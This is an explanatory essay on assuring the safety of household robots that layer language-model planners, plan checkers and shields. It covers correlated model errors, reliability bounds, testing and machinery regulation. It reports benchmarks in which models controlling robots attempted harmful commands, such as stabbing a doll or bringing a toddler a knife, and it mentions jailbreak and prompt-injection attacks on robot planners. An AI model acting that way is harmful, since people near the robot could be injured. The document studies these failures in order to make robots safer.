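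Separate maps can still depend on the same sensor. The older laser scanner on the Vision 60 robot missed thin wires and table edges, so every check that used its measurements had the same blind spots. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) cite a similar problem in aviation, the 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia. The cause was a poor method for removing false spikes from measurements of the wing's angle to the airflow, and this part of the software had no differently designed backup.

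A mistaken specification can defeat separate sensors as well. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that seemed healthier sent the commands, but a fault in that computer kept them from reaching the pumps. An independent device measured the fuel and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer was specified to ignore it unless both control computers had failed.

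Littlewood and Rushby attribute both the lost commands and the ignored alarm to one conceptual error about how to judge a computer's health. They suspect the designers ignored the independent device to avoid false alarms. A household robot could have a similar error if its specification defined "hot" as "on a lit burner". Once the robot lifted the pan off the stove, every layer that used this definition would treat the pan as cold.

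### How often language models make the same mistakes

When several layers use language models, the layers can fail together because the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For one vision-language model and a related text-only model, the figure was 97%. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, which suggests that more accurate models may not fail more independently.

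These figures cannot be used directly for a safety check that only approves or rejects, because two such checks always agree when both are wrong. What matters is how often both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this through the two error rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation $\rho$ between the errors:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

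Suppose two models each approve 10% of unsafe plans:

| Correlation | Unsafe plans that both approve | Share of one model's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The two middle values come from Gorbett and colleagues, who had 15 open-weight models judge whether short claims were true. They used simple classifiers called probes to read each model's judgments from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

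With one type of probe, changing families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs differed far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so an engineer should choose a second model by its measured errors rather than its maker. In the example above, halving one model's error rate at a correlation of 0.36 would reduce the share of unsafe plans that both approve from 4.2% to 2.9%, a larger reduction than the one from changing families.

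Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester could ask two models to judge "the pan is cool enough to touch" and "the pan is too hot to touch" separately. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whatever the pan's temperature. The test misses the shared error if both models consistently call a hot pan cool. The method detected 30% to 78% of shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the conditions.

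Larger panels of models have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

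At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

A robot that acted only on unanimous verdicts would be wrong less often, but it would act in only about a third of cases. The nine models agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were still wrong. This was a difficult task on which people often disagree, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Neither study used robot plans, so the correlations for a plan checker could be higher or lower.

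### Evidence from independently written programs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. If the programs failed independently, three mediocre ones could form a very reliable system.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They did not allow the students to discuss the project with each other, and they accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran each program on a million more.

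Every program was right in more than 99% of tests, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together in two of those tests.

Copying does not explain this, because the shared faults that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. In another case, more than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The specification was correct in both cases, but the students had found the same parts of the problem hard.

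Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application and don't claim that N-version programming is useless. Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

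Later theory explains how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Suppose half of all hazards are easy and half are hard, and two layers each miss 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones. Each layer misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both layers miss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.19^2) \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8% of hazards, instead of 1%. A miss by the first layer is a sign that the hazard is hard, which makes a miss by the second more likely. In general, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of the difficulty, which measures how far the same cases are hard for both.

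The covariance can also be negative, in which case both layers miss the same hazard less often than two independent layers would. If the hazards that are hard for one layer are easy for the other, both miss only 0.01 × 0.19, or about 0.2%.

*Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs so cheap to write. A manufacturer could now order twenty versions of a plan checker in an afternoon. If related models write them, though, the versions may share more faults than the students' programs did.

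### A component that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is justified. Their work grew out of the protection system for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software and may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it needs to shut down the reactor. The secondary system uses simple wired circuits. Either can shut down the reactor by itself.

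The secondary system is simple enough that it may contain no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If $p_A$ is the probability that the complex system fails on a demand and $p_B$ is the probability that the simple one is imperfect, then

$$P(\text{both fail on a demand}) \leq p_A \times p_B$$

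The protection fails only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. In their proof, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect simple system, that it fails whenever the complex one does. Imperfection is a permanent property of the design, so it gives no information about whether the complex system will fail on a given demand. Littlewood and Rushby can therefore multiply the probability that the complex system fails by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, even though they could not multiply the two systems' failure rates.

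In practice, nobody knows $p_A$ or $p_B$ exactly, and a doubt about one can be a reason to doubt the other. If the complex system fails in a test, for instance, its developers may have misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby put all such common causes into a separate term, $C$. With $P_A$ and $P_B$ as the assessors' estimates, the bound becomes approximately

$$C + P_A \times P_B$$

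They suggest $10^{-5}$ for $C$, $10^{-3}$ for $P_A$ and $10^{-2}$ for $P_B$, which gives about two failures in 100,000 demands. Reducing both $P_A$ and $P_B$ to $10^{-4}$ would shrink their product to one in 100 million, but $C$ would keep the total at about one in 100,000.

An alternative rule avoids choosing a value for $C$. If assessors are 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% confident that $p_B$ is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below $10^{-8}$, because the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a component that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

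For this result, a component counts as perfect only if it never fails on any demand, however long it operates. A valid proof of correctness is not enough, because it shows only that the software meets its specification, which may be wrong. If a test during the safety assessment reveals even one failure, the component is not perfect and engineers have to replace it.

### Whether a verified shield qualifies

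Littlewood and Rushby's perfection covers the whole design, including how a component obtains its information, so a shield with a proven control envelope can still be imperfect because of its sensors. Such a shield seems a natural choice for the simple component, with the learned planner and its other checks as the complex one. But if its camera can miss a child behind a cupboard door, the shield is known to be imperfect, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound equals $p_A$. The shield then does not lower the bound, although it may prevent most accidents in practice.

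The reactor's secondary system needs sensors too, but Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures such as a broken sensor, because engineers understand them well and consider them rare compared with design faults. When a working camera system fails to recognise a crouching child, it has reached a limit of its design, and such limits are neither rare nor well understood.

An assessor could instead separate the shield's logic from its sensing. Let $s$ be the probability that the sensing assumption fails on a demand, and let $p_B$ now refer only to the logic. If the shield does no harm of its own, a cautious bound is

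$$s + p_A \times p_B$$

Suppose the sensors miss the danger in one demand out of 1,000, the planner and its checks fail in one out of 100, and the logic has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The bound is then 0.001 + 0.0001, or 0.11%. Better sensing would reduce the bound much more than a flawless proof of the logic, which would remove only the second term and leave 0.10%.

The condition that the shield does no harm is also hard to meet. At Sizewell B, a fault in one system cannot stop the other from shutting down the reactor. By contrast, a shield that corrects motor commands sets the final command, so it can turn a safe command into a dangerous one, for example by steering the arm away from a box and towards a child it hasn't detected. A component that can only slow the arm interferes less, but even slowing can be harmful when someone is about to walk into the pan's path.

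Simpler limits come closer to never failing. A circuit that caps the motors' speed has far fewer ways to fail because it does not need to detect a child. Assessors could plausibly claim that it always enforces the cap. But that claim covers only speed, and a robot moving slowly can still burn someone with a hot pan.

### What real diversity would require

Layers are diverse if they tend to fail in different cases, and using different brands does little to ensure this. Nuclear plants often base their protection on different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. A kitchen robot could similarly detect hot pans by combining a thermal sensor with a record of which burners have been on. The record would still work if steam interfered with the sensor, and the sensor would detect a hot pan from the oven, which the record would miss.

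Kim and colleagues also recommend extra sensors to check what the robot perceives. These help only if their readings reach a layer by a separate route. If the software merges every measurement into one scene model, a mistake in the merging affects all the layers. At least one layer should therefore use raw measurements. For example, a shield could read distances directly from its own sensor.

Layers can also differ in the inputs they receive. RoboGuard's planner and guard used the same language model, but only the planner received the attacker's message. This removed one shared cause of failure without changing the model. Both still relied on the same scene graph.

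Bensalem and colleagues suggest using a different language model in each layer and basing the shield on equations of motion that share nothing with those models. They expect some correlation to remain, partly because every layer examines the same plan. Kim and colleagues call for ways to measure how much risk of failure a guard shares with the planner. The most direct way to measure this is to give all the layers the same hazardous cases and record which layers miss each one. Separate miss rates for each layer do not show how often the layers miss the same case.

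A mistaken specification is harder to guard against, because every layer may satisfy it. Littlewood and Rushby advise engineers to monitor the claims in the overall safety argument rather than the requirements of individual components. In the kitchen, one monitor could check that nothing above 50 °C comes within a metre of a child, regardless of how "hot" is defined in the other layers. Someone who did not write the original rules should write this requirement, starting from the possible injuries.

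Diversity also increases false blocks, because any one layer can stop the robot and diverse layers wrongly block different actions. If three layers each block 5% of safe actions, together they block 5% when they all block the same ones, but about 14% when their errors are independent.

Littlewood and Rushby treat unnecessary activations as a separate risk. A layer can miss a danger only when one is present, but it can raise a false alarm at any time. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 1,000 tasks. The inaccurate but independent third layer described earlier would prevent about 13 accidents in a million tasks. If it also stopped the robot unnecessarily in 5% of tasks, it would add 50,000 stops, some of them while the robot was holding a hot pan. If one in every 4,000 of those stops caused an injury, the benefit would be cancelled.

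## Testing and certifying a complete stack

Layers that pass their own tests can still make a robot unsafe or useless when combined. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes "system failures", in which components work as specified but interact in unanticipated ways. Its examples include the Chernobyl accident and the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, though component faults also contributed to some such disasters. A robot that freezes while holding a hot pan because its plan checker and shield use different distances would fail in the same way, and testing the two layers separately would not reveal the mismatch.

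Each layer also changes the inputs to the next. If engineers test a shield on a planner's usual movements and then add a plan checker, the planner starts revising rejected plans and the shield receives different movements. The shield's measured miss rate may no longer apply.

### Good answers and unsafe actions

In the test by Cui and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra approved 0.4% of harmful requests when it had to choose a response to an image and an instruction. In September 2026, the evaluation group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which models controlled a real two-armed robot. The commands included stabbing a baby doll, heating a can of compressed air on a stove, and mixing bleach with ammonia. According to the Chinese news report *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (凤凰网, 2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful action in 97% of trials and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 80%. *AI robot arms were told to stab,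 burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model that refused one task every time.

The two tests used different commands, and RoboHarm sometimes worded its commands indirectly, calling the doll "the thing that is not bread", so their results are not directly comparable. Even so, a manufacturer that relied on the 0.4% figure would have badly misjudged the robot.

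A third system, the vision-language-action model MolmoAct2, never refused a task, but completed only 6% of the harmful ones. It lacked the skill to do much damage, so a more skilful version could be more dangerous. Testers can detect this risk only if they also measure how well the robot performs ordinary tasks.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) compared models' answers with their actions in the same six everyday situations. The five latest generally available Claude models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when they received the situations as text. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use.

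### Removing layers and injecting faults

To test a complete stack, engineers need a fixed set of tasks that includes every hazard the layers should catch and plenty of safe requests. A set with only hazards, like SafeGate's 30 simulated scenarios, cannot reveal false blocks. The engineers run the set with all layers on, then remove one layer at a time.

Removing single layers can give a misleading picture when two of them guard against the same hazard. These invented results are for 100 runs in which the planner tries to carry a hot pan past a child:

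| Layers in use | Runs that endanger the child |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| All except the plan checker | 3 |
| All except the shield | 3 |
| All except the plan checker and the shield | 60 |

The last row shows that the two layers back each other up, although the second and third rows alone suggest that neither does much. Four layers have 16 possible combinations, few enough to test in simulation. On a physical robot, the testers would use a mannequin and warm water.

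They also need to inject faults into the scene model, since most layers rely on it:

| Injected fault | What the testers check |
|---|---|
| The hot pan's label changes to "cold" | Does any layer still keep it away from people? |
| The child disappears from the scene model | Does the shield detect the child with its own sensor? |
| The child's position is half a second old | Does the robot keep a larger distance? |
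| The pan's listed mass is 1.5 kg too low | Does the arm put the pan down when the load is too high? |

Tests should also introduce faults through the sensors. Feng and colleagues point out that false laser signals can impair obstacle detection, and that checks on a command's meaning may not reveal the problem.

For each run, the testers record harm and hazardous situations, false blocks, task success, and the delay the layers add. They should also record how the run ends, because a robot that stops with a full pan in its gripper is in a different state from one that has put it down. Running every configuration from the same starting positions makes the comparison more precise. Without this pairing, the testers need about 1,100 runs per configuration for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 4% to 2%.

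### What SENTINEL measures at each stage

The closest published evaluation is by Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, whose results include models from 2026. They test a planner at three stages:

1. **Meaning.** The model translates a written safety requirement into temporal logic, and a program checks whether the formula is logically equivalent to a reference.
2. **Plan.** The model plans 91 long household tasks in the simulator VirtualHome, and a program checks the steps against the reference rules.
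3. **Trajectory.** The model's actions run in another simulator, AI2-THOR, five times per task. A program merges the runs into a tree that branches wherever they diverge, then looks for a branch that breaks a rule.

| Model | Requirements translated correctly | Plans both safe and successful | Runs both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
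| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |

The simulators and tasks differ, so the drop from plans to runs does not measure execution errors alone. The ranking of the models within each column is still informative. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best results for meaning and planning, so a tester who stopped after those two tests would have chosen it, but only 15% of its runs were safe and successful.

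Zhan and colleagues attribute many unsafe runs to errors in details such as the coordinates a model supplies, and to motion controllers without built-in safety guarantees. A shield might catch some of these errors, but the study does not test this, because it compares planners without adding or removing protective layers. It also examines only sampled runs, so it cannot prove that violations never occur.

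Using a language model to score safety tests could greatly understate the harm rate. In the study, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly labelled 95% of the safe runs but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either by calling them safe or by identifying the wrong problem. The formal checker's feedback also helped the planner more than the language model's did, raising the share of safe and successful runs by 14.6% rather than 8.5% over up to three rounds.

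### Hazards that appear during a household task

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model notices hazards that appear while it works. In one task, a robot must put an apple on a plate and discovers that the plate is dirty only after opening a cupboard. If it puts the apple down first and wipes the plate afterwards, the final scene looks fine, but the apple has touched the dirt. The benchmark therefore checks each safety condition before or after the step that makes it relevant. It has 161 simulated scenarios with 388 hazards.

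The researchers gave the models three levels of help:

| Help in the prompt | GPT-4o: completed | GPT-4o: completed safely | Gemini 2.5 Pro: completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general reminder about safety | 81.3% | 33.8% | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| An instruction to identify the risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| The exact safety conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 66.3% | 58.8% |

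With only a general safety reminder, GPT-4o completed most tasks but violated a safety condition in more than half of those it completed. When asked to think about risks first, it completed fewer tasks and did not complete more of them safely. It did much better when given the exact safety conditions, which suggests that its main difficulty was recognising hazards. A plan checker with the right rules could supply that knowledge, but one that relies on a similar model to find hazards may miss the same ones.

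These two models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. Nothing in the benchmark's simulated home changes unless the robot changes it. No child can walk in, so the benchmark cannot test a whole stack in the situation where its shield matters most.

### How many trials are enough

If a robot has a true accident rate of $p$, the chance that it completes $n$ independent trials without an accident is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a perfect record is

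$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 trials without a failure, this upper limit is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes many more:

| Failures during the test | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

The testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they start again after every failure and report only the first perfect series, the result is much weaker evidence of safety. A robot with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials in a row, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such series.

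The trials must also be representative. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must draw them at random from the situations the system will meet, in proportion to how often each occurs. The test environment must reproduce the real one, and the method for deciding whether a trial failed must be correct.

Repeated trials in one kitchen add less information than trials in different kitchens, because the lighting, floor and furniture stay the same. If testers run 300 trials in each of ten kitchens and the results within a kitchen have a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of trials is

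$$\frac{3{,}000}{1 + 299 \times 0.1} \approx 97$$

A perfect record would then support an upper limit of about 3% instead of 0.1%.

Rare hazards need separate trials. If a child walks in during one task out of 1,000, then 3,000 ordinary tasks include only about three such events, too few to test the shield well. Testers could instead stage 3,000 entrances. If none leads to harm, the risk per entrance is below one in 1,000, and the risk from this hazard is below one in a million per task. This works only if children walk in as often as assumed and the staged entrances resemble real ones.

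### What a model update does to old evidence

Parada announced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version 103 days later, on 10 November. At five minutes per trial, a single robot running day and night needs about ten days for 3,000 trials. Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials, or 104 days with ten robots, by which time the next model would already be out.

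Updating the planner affects some evidence more than the rest. A proof of the control envelope and measurements of the brakes remain valid if the shield, robot and sensors stay the same. Even then, engineers should check that the new planner does not slow down the shield by using more of a computer they share.

When a robot's planning model is replaced, the existing rates of harm, false blocks and task success describe only the old combination of planner and safety layers. They do not bound the new model's failure rate without an argument that it behaves similarly. The shield's miss rate can also change, because a new planner may bring the robot into different situations. Risk thresholds need to be recalibrated on new data for the same reason.

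Repeating a fixed set of difficult cases after each update is a quick way to find new faults. But a perfect score on 300 such cases does not show that the robot will fail less than 1% of the time in use, because the cases are not a random sample of household tasks and the developer may have trained the new model on them.

### What machinery standards require

Machinery standards focus on safety functions, which are actions a control system takes to reduce a specific risk, such as stopping an arm when a person comes within a set distance. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, grades these functions from performance level (PL) a to e. Engineers determine the required level from how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it.

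| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

Testing directly, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million per hour would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years on one robot. Engineers instead calculate the rate from component reliability, circuit arrangement, and the share of dangerous faults that the system detects by itself. They also have to guard against common-cause failures and follow a development process that limits design errors.

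The standard sorts arrangements into categories. In Category 3, a single fault must not disable the safety function, and the system must detect the fault where reasonably practicable. Designers usually achieve this with two channels, either of which can stop the machine.

Other standards apply this approach to particular robots. ISO 10218:2025 specifies the safety functions needed for industrial robots and their installation, and incorporates the requirements for work near people from ISO/TS 15066. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, also covers harm from a robot's own wrong decisions, so a manufacturer's safety assessment has to cover dangerous plans.

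A shield fits this framework fairly well. It can have a defined input (such as a measured distance), a defined output (such as a stop command), and a deadline. Engineers can work out what happens if a wire breaks or a processor freezes.

A language model that judges plans is much harder to certify. It can approve a dangerous plan while its hardware works perfectly, and component reliability data doesn't cover such mistakes. Engineers also have no complete specification of a safe plan to test it against, and its response time can vary by seconds. They can still use it to reduce risk, but they would have trouble claiming a performance level for it. A shield loses much of its advantage if it relies on a neural network to detect people, because the network can also fail while its hardware works perfectly.

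### An edge system that aims at PL d

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a prototype that combines a neural network with the two-channel design of conventional safety systems. A language model is used only during design, to turn safety requirements into a formula that engineers check. While the robot works, two inexpensive computer boards each process camera images, detect people and decide whether the robot should slow down or stop. Each board also monitors the other's signals and voltage.

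Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the time from image capture to decision averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, with a maximum of 58. The researchers also injected faults:

| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| The neural processor freezes | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| The supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| A board stops sending its status signal | 52 ms | 40 s |
| A sensor fails | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

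The two-second wait for a sensor fault is meant to avoid false alarms. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time, so the other board has to protect them, which it can do only if the same fault hasn't affected its camera. During a 40-second restart, the robot has only one working channel.

The paper's full title calls the architecture "ISO-compliant", but Huang and colleagues describe the work as a practical path towards Category 3 and PL d, not as a certified system. Their evidence falls well short of what an assessor would need. They measure speed but do not report how often the detector misses a person or give a calculated probability of dangerous failure per hour. Both boards use the same design, so if one detector misses a crouching child, the other may too.

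The distance formula also needs correction for people who keep walking. It requires a separation of

$$d \geq v_{\max} T_{\text{stop}} + 1.5\, d_{\text{brake}}$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the highest speed at which the robot and person approach each other, $T_{\text{stop}}$ is the decision time, and $d_{\text{brake}}$ is the robot's braking distance. For a robot moving at 1.0 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s², and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, this gives 0.15 + 0.375, or about 0.53 m. But the robot takes half a second to brake, during which the person walks 0.8 m. The necessary separation is therefore about 1.20 m. Two perfectly reliable boards that applied this formula would both stop the robot too late.

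### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims, and supports these with evidence such as proofs, measurements and test results. For the pan, part of one might look like this:

```
CLAIM   Nobody gets burned by a pan that the robot carries

  1   The robot treats every hot pan as hot
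      Evidence: tests of the thermal sensor and burner record

  2   The robot detects people in time
      Evidence: trials with adults and child-sized mannequins,
      some of them partly hidden

  3   The robot stays 1.0 m away from people it detects
      Evidence: envelope proof, brake tests on greasy floors

  4   The robot can put the pan down after a fault
      Evidence: fault-injection trials
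```

A reviewer then looks for ways the main claim could be false even if all the smaller claims are true. Here, a child could run up to the robot after it has stopped. The third claim is also too strong, because the robot cannot keep its distance from somewho approaches faster than it can retreat. The engineers would have to change the design or limit where the robot may carry pans.

Bloomfield and Rushby use such arguments to compare two approaches to AI safety. In the "trustworthiness" approach, engineers try to show that the learned model itself behaves well. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the "dependability" approach, in which engineers rely on the model as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems they understand thoroughly. The layered stack follows the second approach only partly, because a guard usually needs a learned model to recognise a child. Bloomfield and Rushby accept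 that both approaches are necessary, and suggest reducing reliance on learned perception by combining different detectors and dividing the robot's operating conditions into small, well-defined sets.

A good argument about the design can reduce the amount of testing needed. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no relevant faults, and it has run for $n$ hours without failing, it will probably run for another $10n$ hours without failing. Under those assumptions, the probability is at least about 96%. It would be at least 95% without any testing, so nearly all the confidence comes from the analysis of the design.

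This method might suit a simple shield with reliable sensors, but not a learned planner, because nobody can reasonably be 95% sure that such a model has no faults.

Manufacturers can also build up evidence in stages. If the first robots will together run for 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to start, and that year's experience then provides evidence for expanding the fleet. Early users face a higher estimated risk, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider acceptable if the initial risk is low enough. The method assumes that the future resembles the past, so every major model update weakens it.

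### European rules for learned safety components

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers cannot certify these systems themselves, even if they follow a recognised standard.

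The rule applies when the learned system performs a safety function. A neural network that stops a robot arm when it sees a child could therefore need independent assessment, while a learned planner behind a conventional shield might not. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety functions out of learned models. It is less clear whether a network that stops learning before installation counts as "self-evolving".

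The regulation also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour stay within its defined task and movement space, which is similar to a control envelope. Some household appliances fall under other EU product laws, so the maker of a kitchen robot first has to work out which rules apply.

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment under certain EU laws. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. The amendment is also meant to reduce overlap between the Act and product laws, so some requirements for robots may come through the Machinery Regulation rather than the Act. The postponement does not delay the Machinery Regulation's own requirements.

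### What developers publish and outsiders can check

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice can cover the holes in another. The company warns that the models' ability to stop a robot near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It also says that it has not tested the models on every type of robot and that users are responsible for operating them safely.

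Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends combining the vision-language-action model with safety-critical controllers that are designed for the particular robot to prevent collisions and limit force. The robot's manufacturer would therefore need to supply much of the evidence that machinery standards require.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for the reasoning model, prohibits safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Carrying hot oil past a child seems to fall under that prohibition, whatever safety layers the robot has.

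The newest release, Gemini Robotics 2.5, comes with more safety measurements, and Parada presents it as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the reasoning model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of attacks on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a new open-source benchmark of attempts to trick robot models into unsafe behaviour. That is a good result, but if each attack had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 200 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

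The same announcement includes a 96% success rate in a pilot at a Mercedes-Benz factory. The earlier figure measures one model's resistance to attacks, and the success rate does not distinguish a harmless failure, such as a dropped box, from a dangerous one, so neither is a harm rate for a complete robot.

Outsiders can run the open-source benchmark on other models and test Gemini Robotics ER 2 through its public programming interface. But only selected testers can use the vision-language-action model that moves the robot, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). To measure how much protection a particular stack provides, an outside group would need both models, the robot and its low-level controllers, permission to switch off each layer, and a record of every command that the layers changed or blocked.
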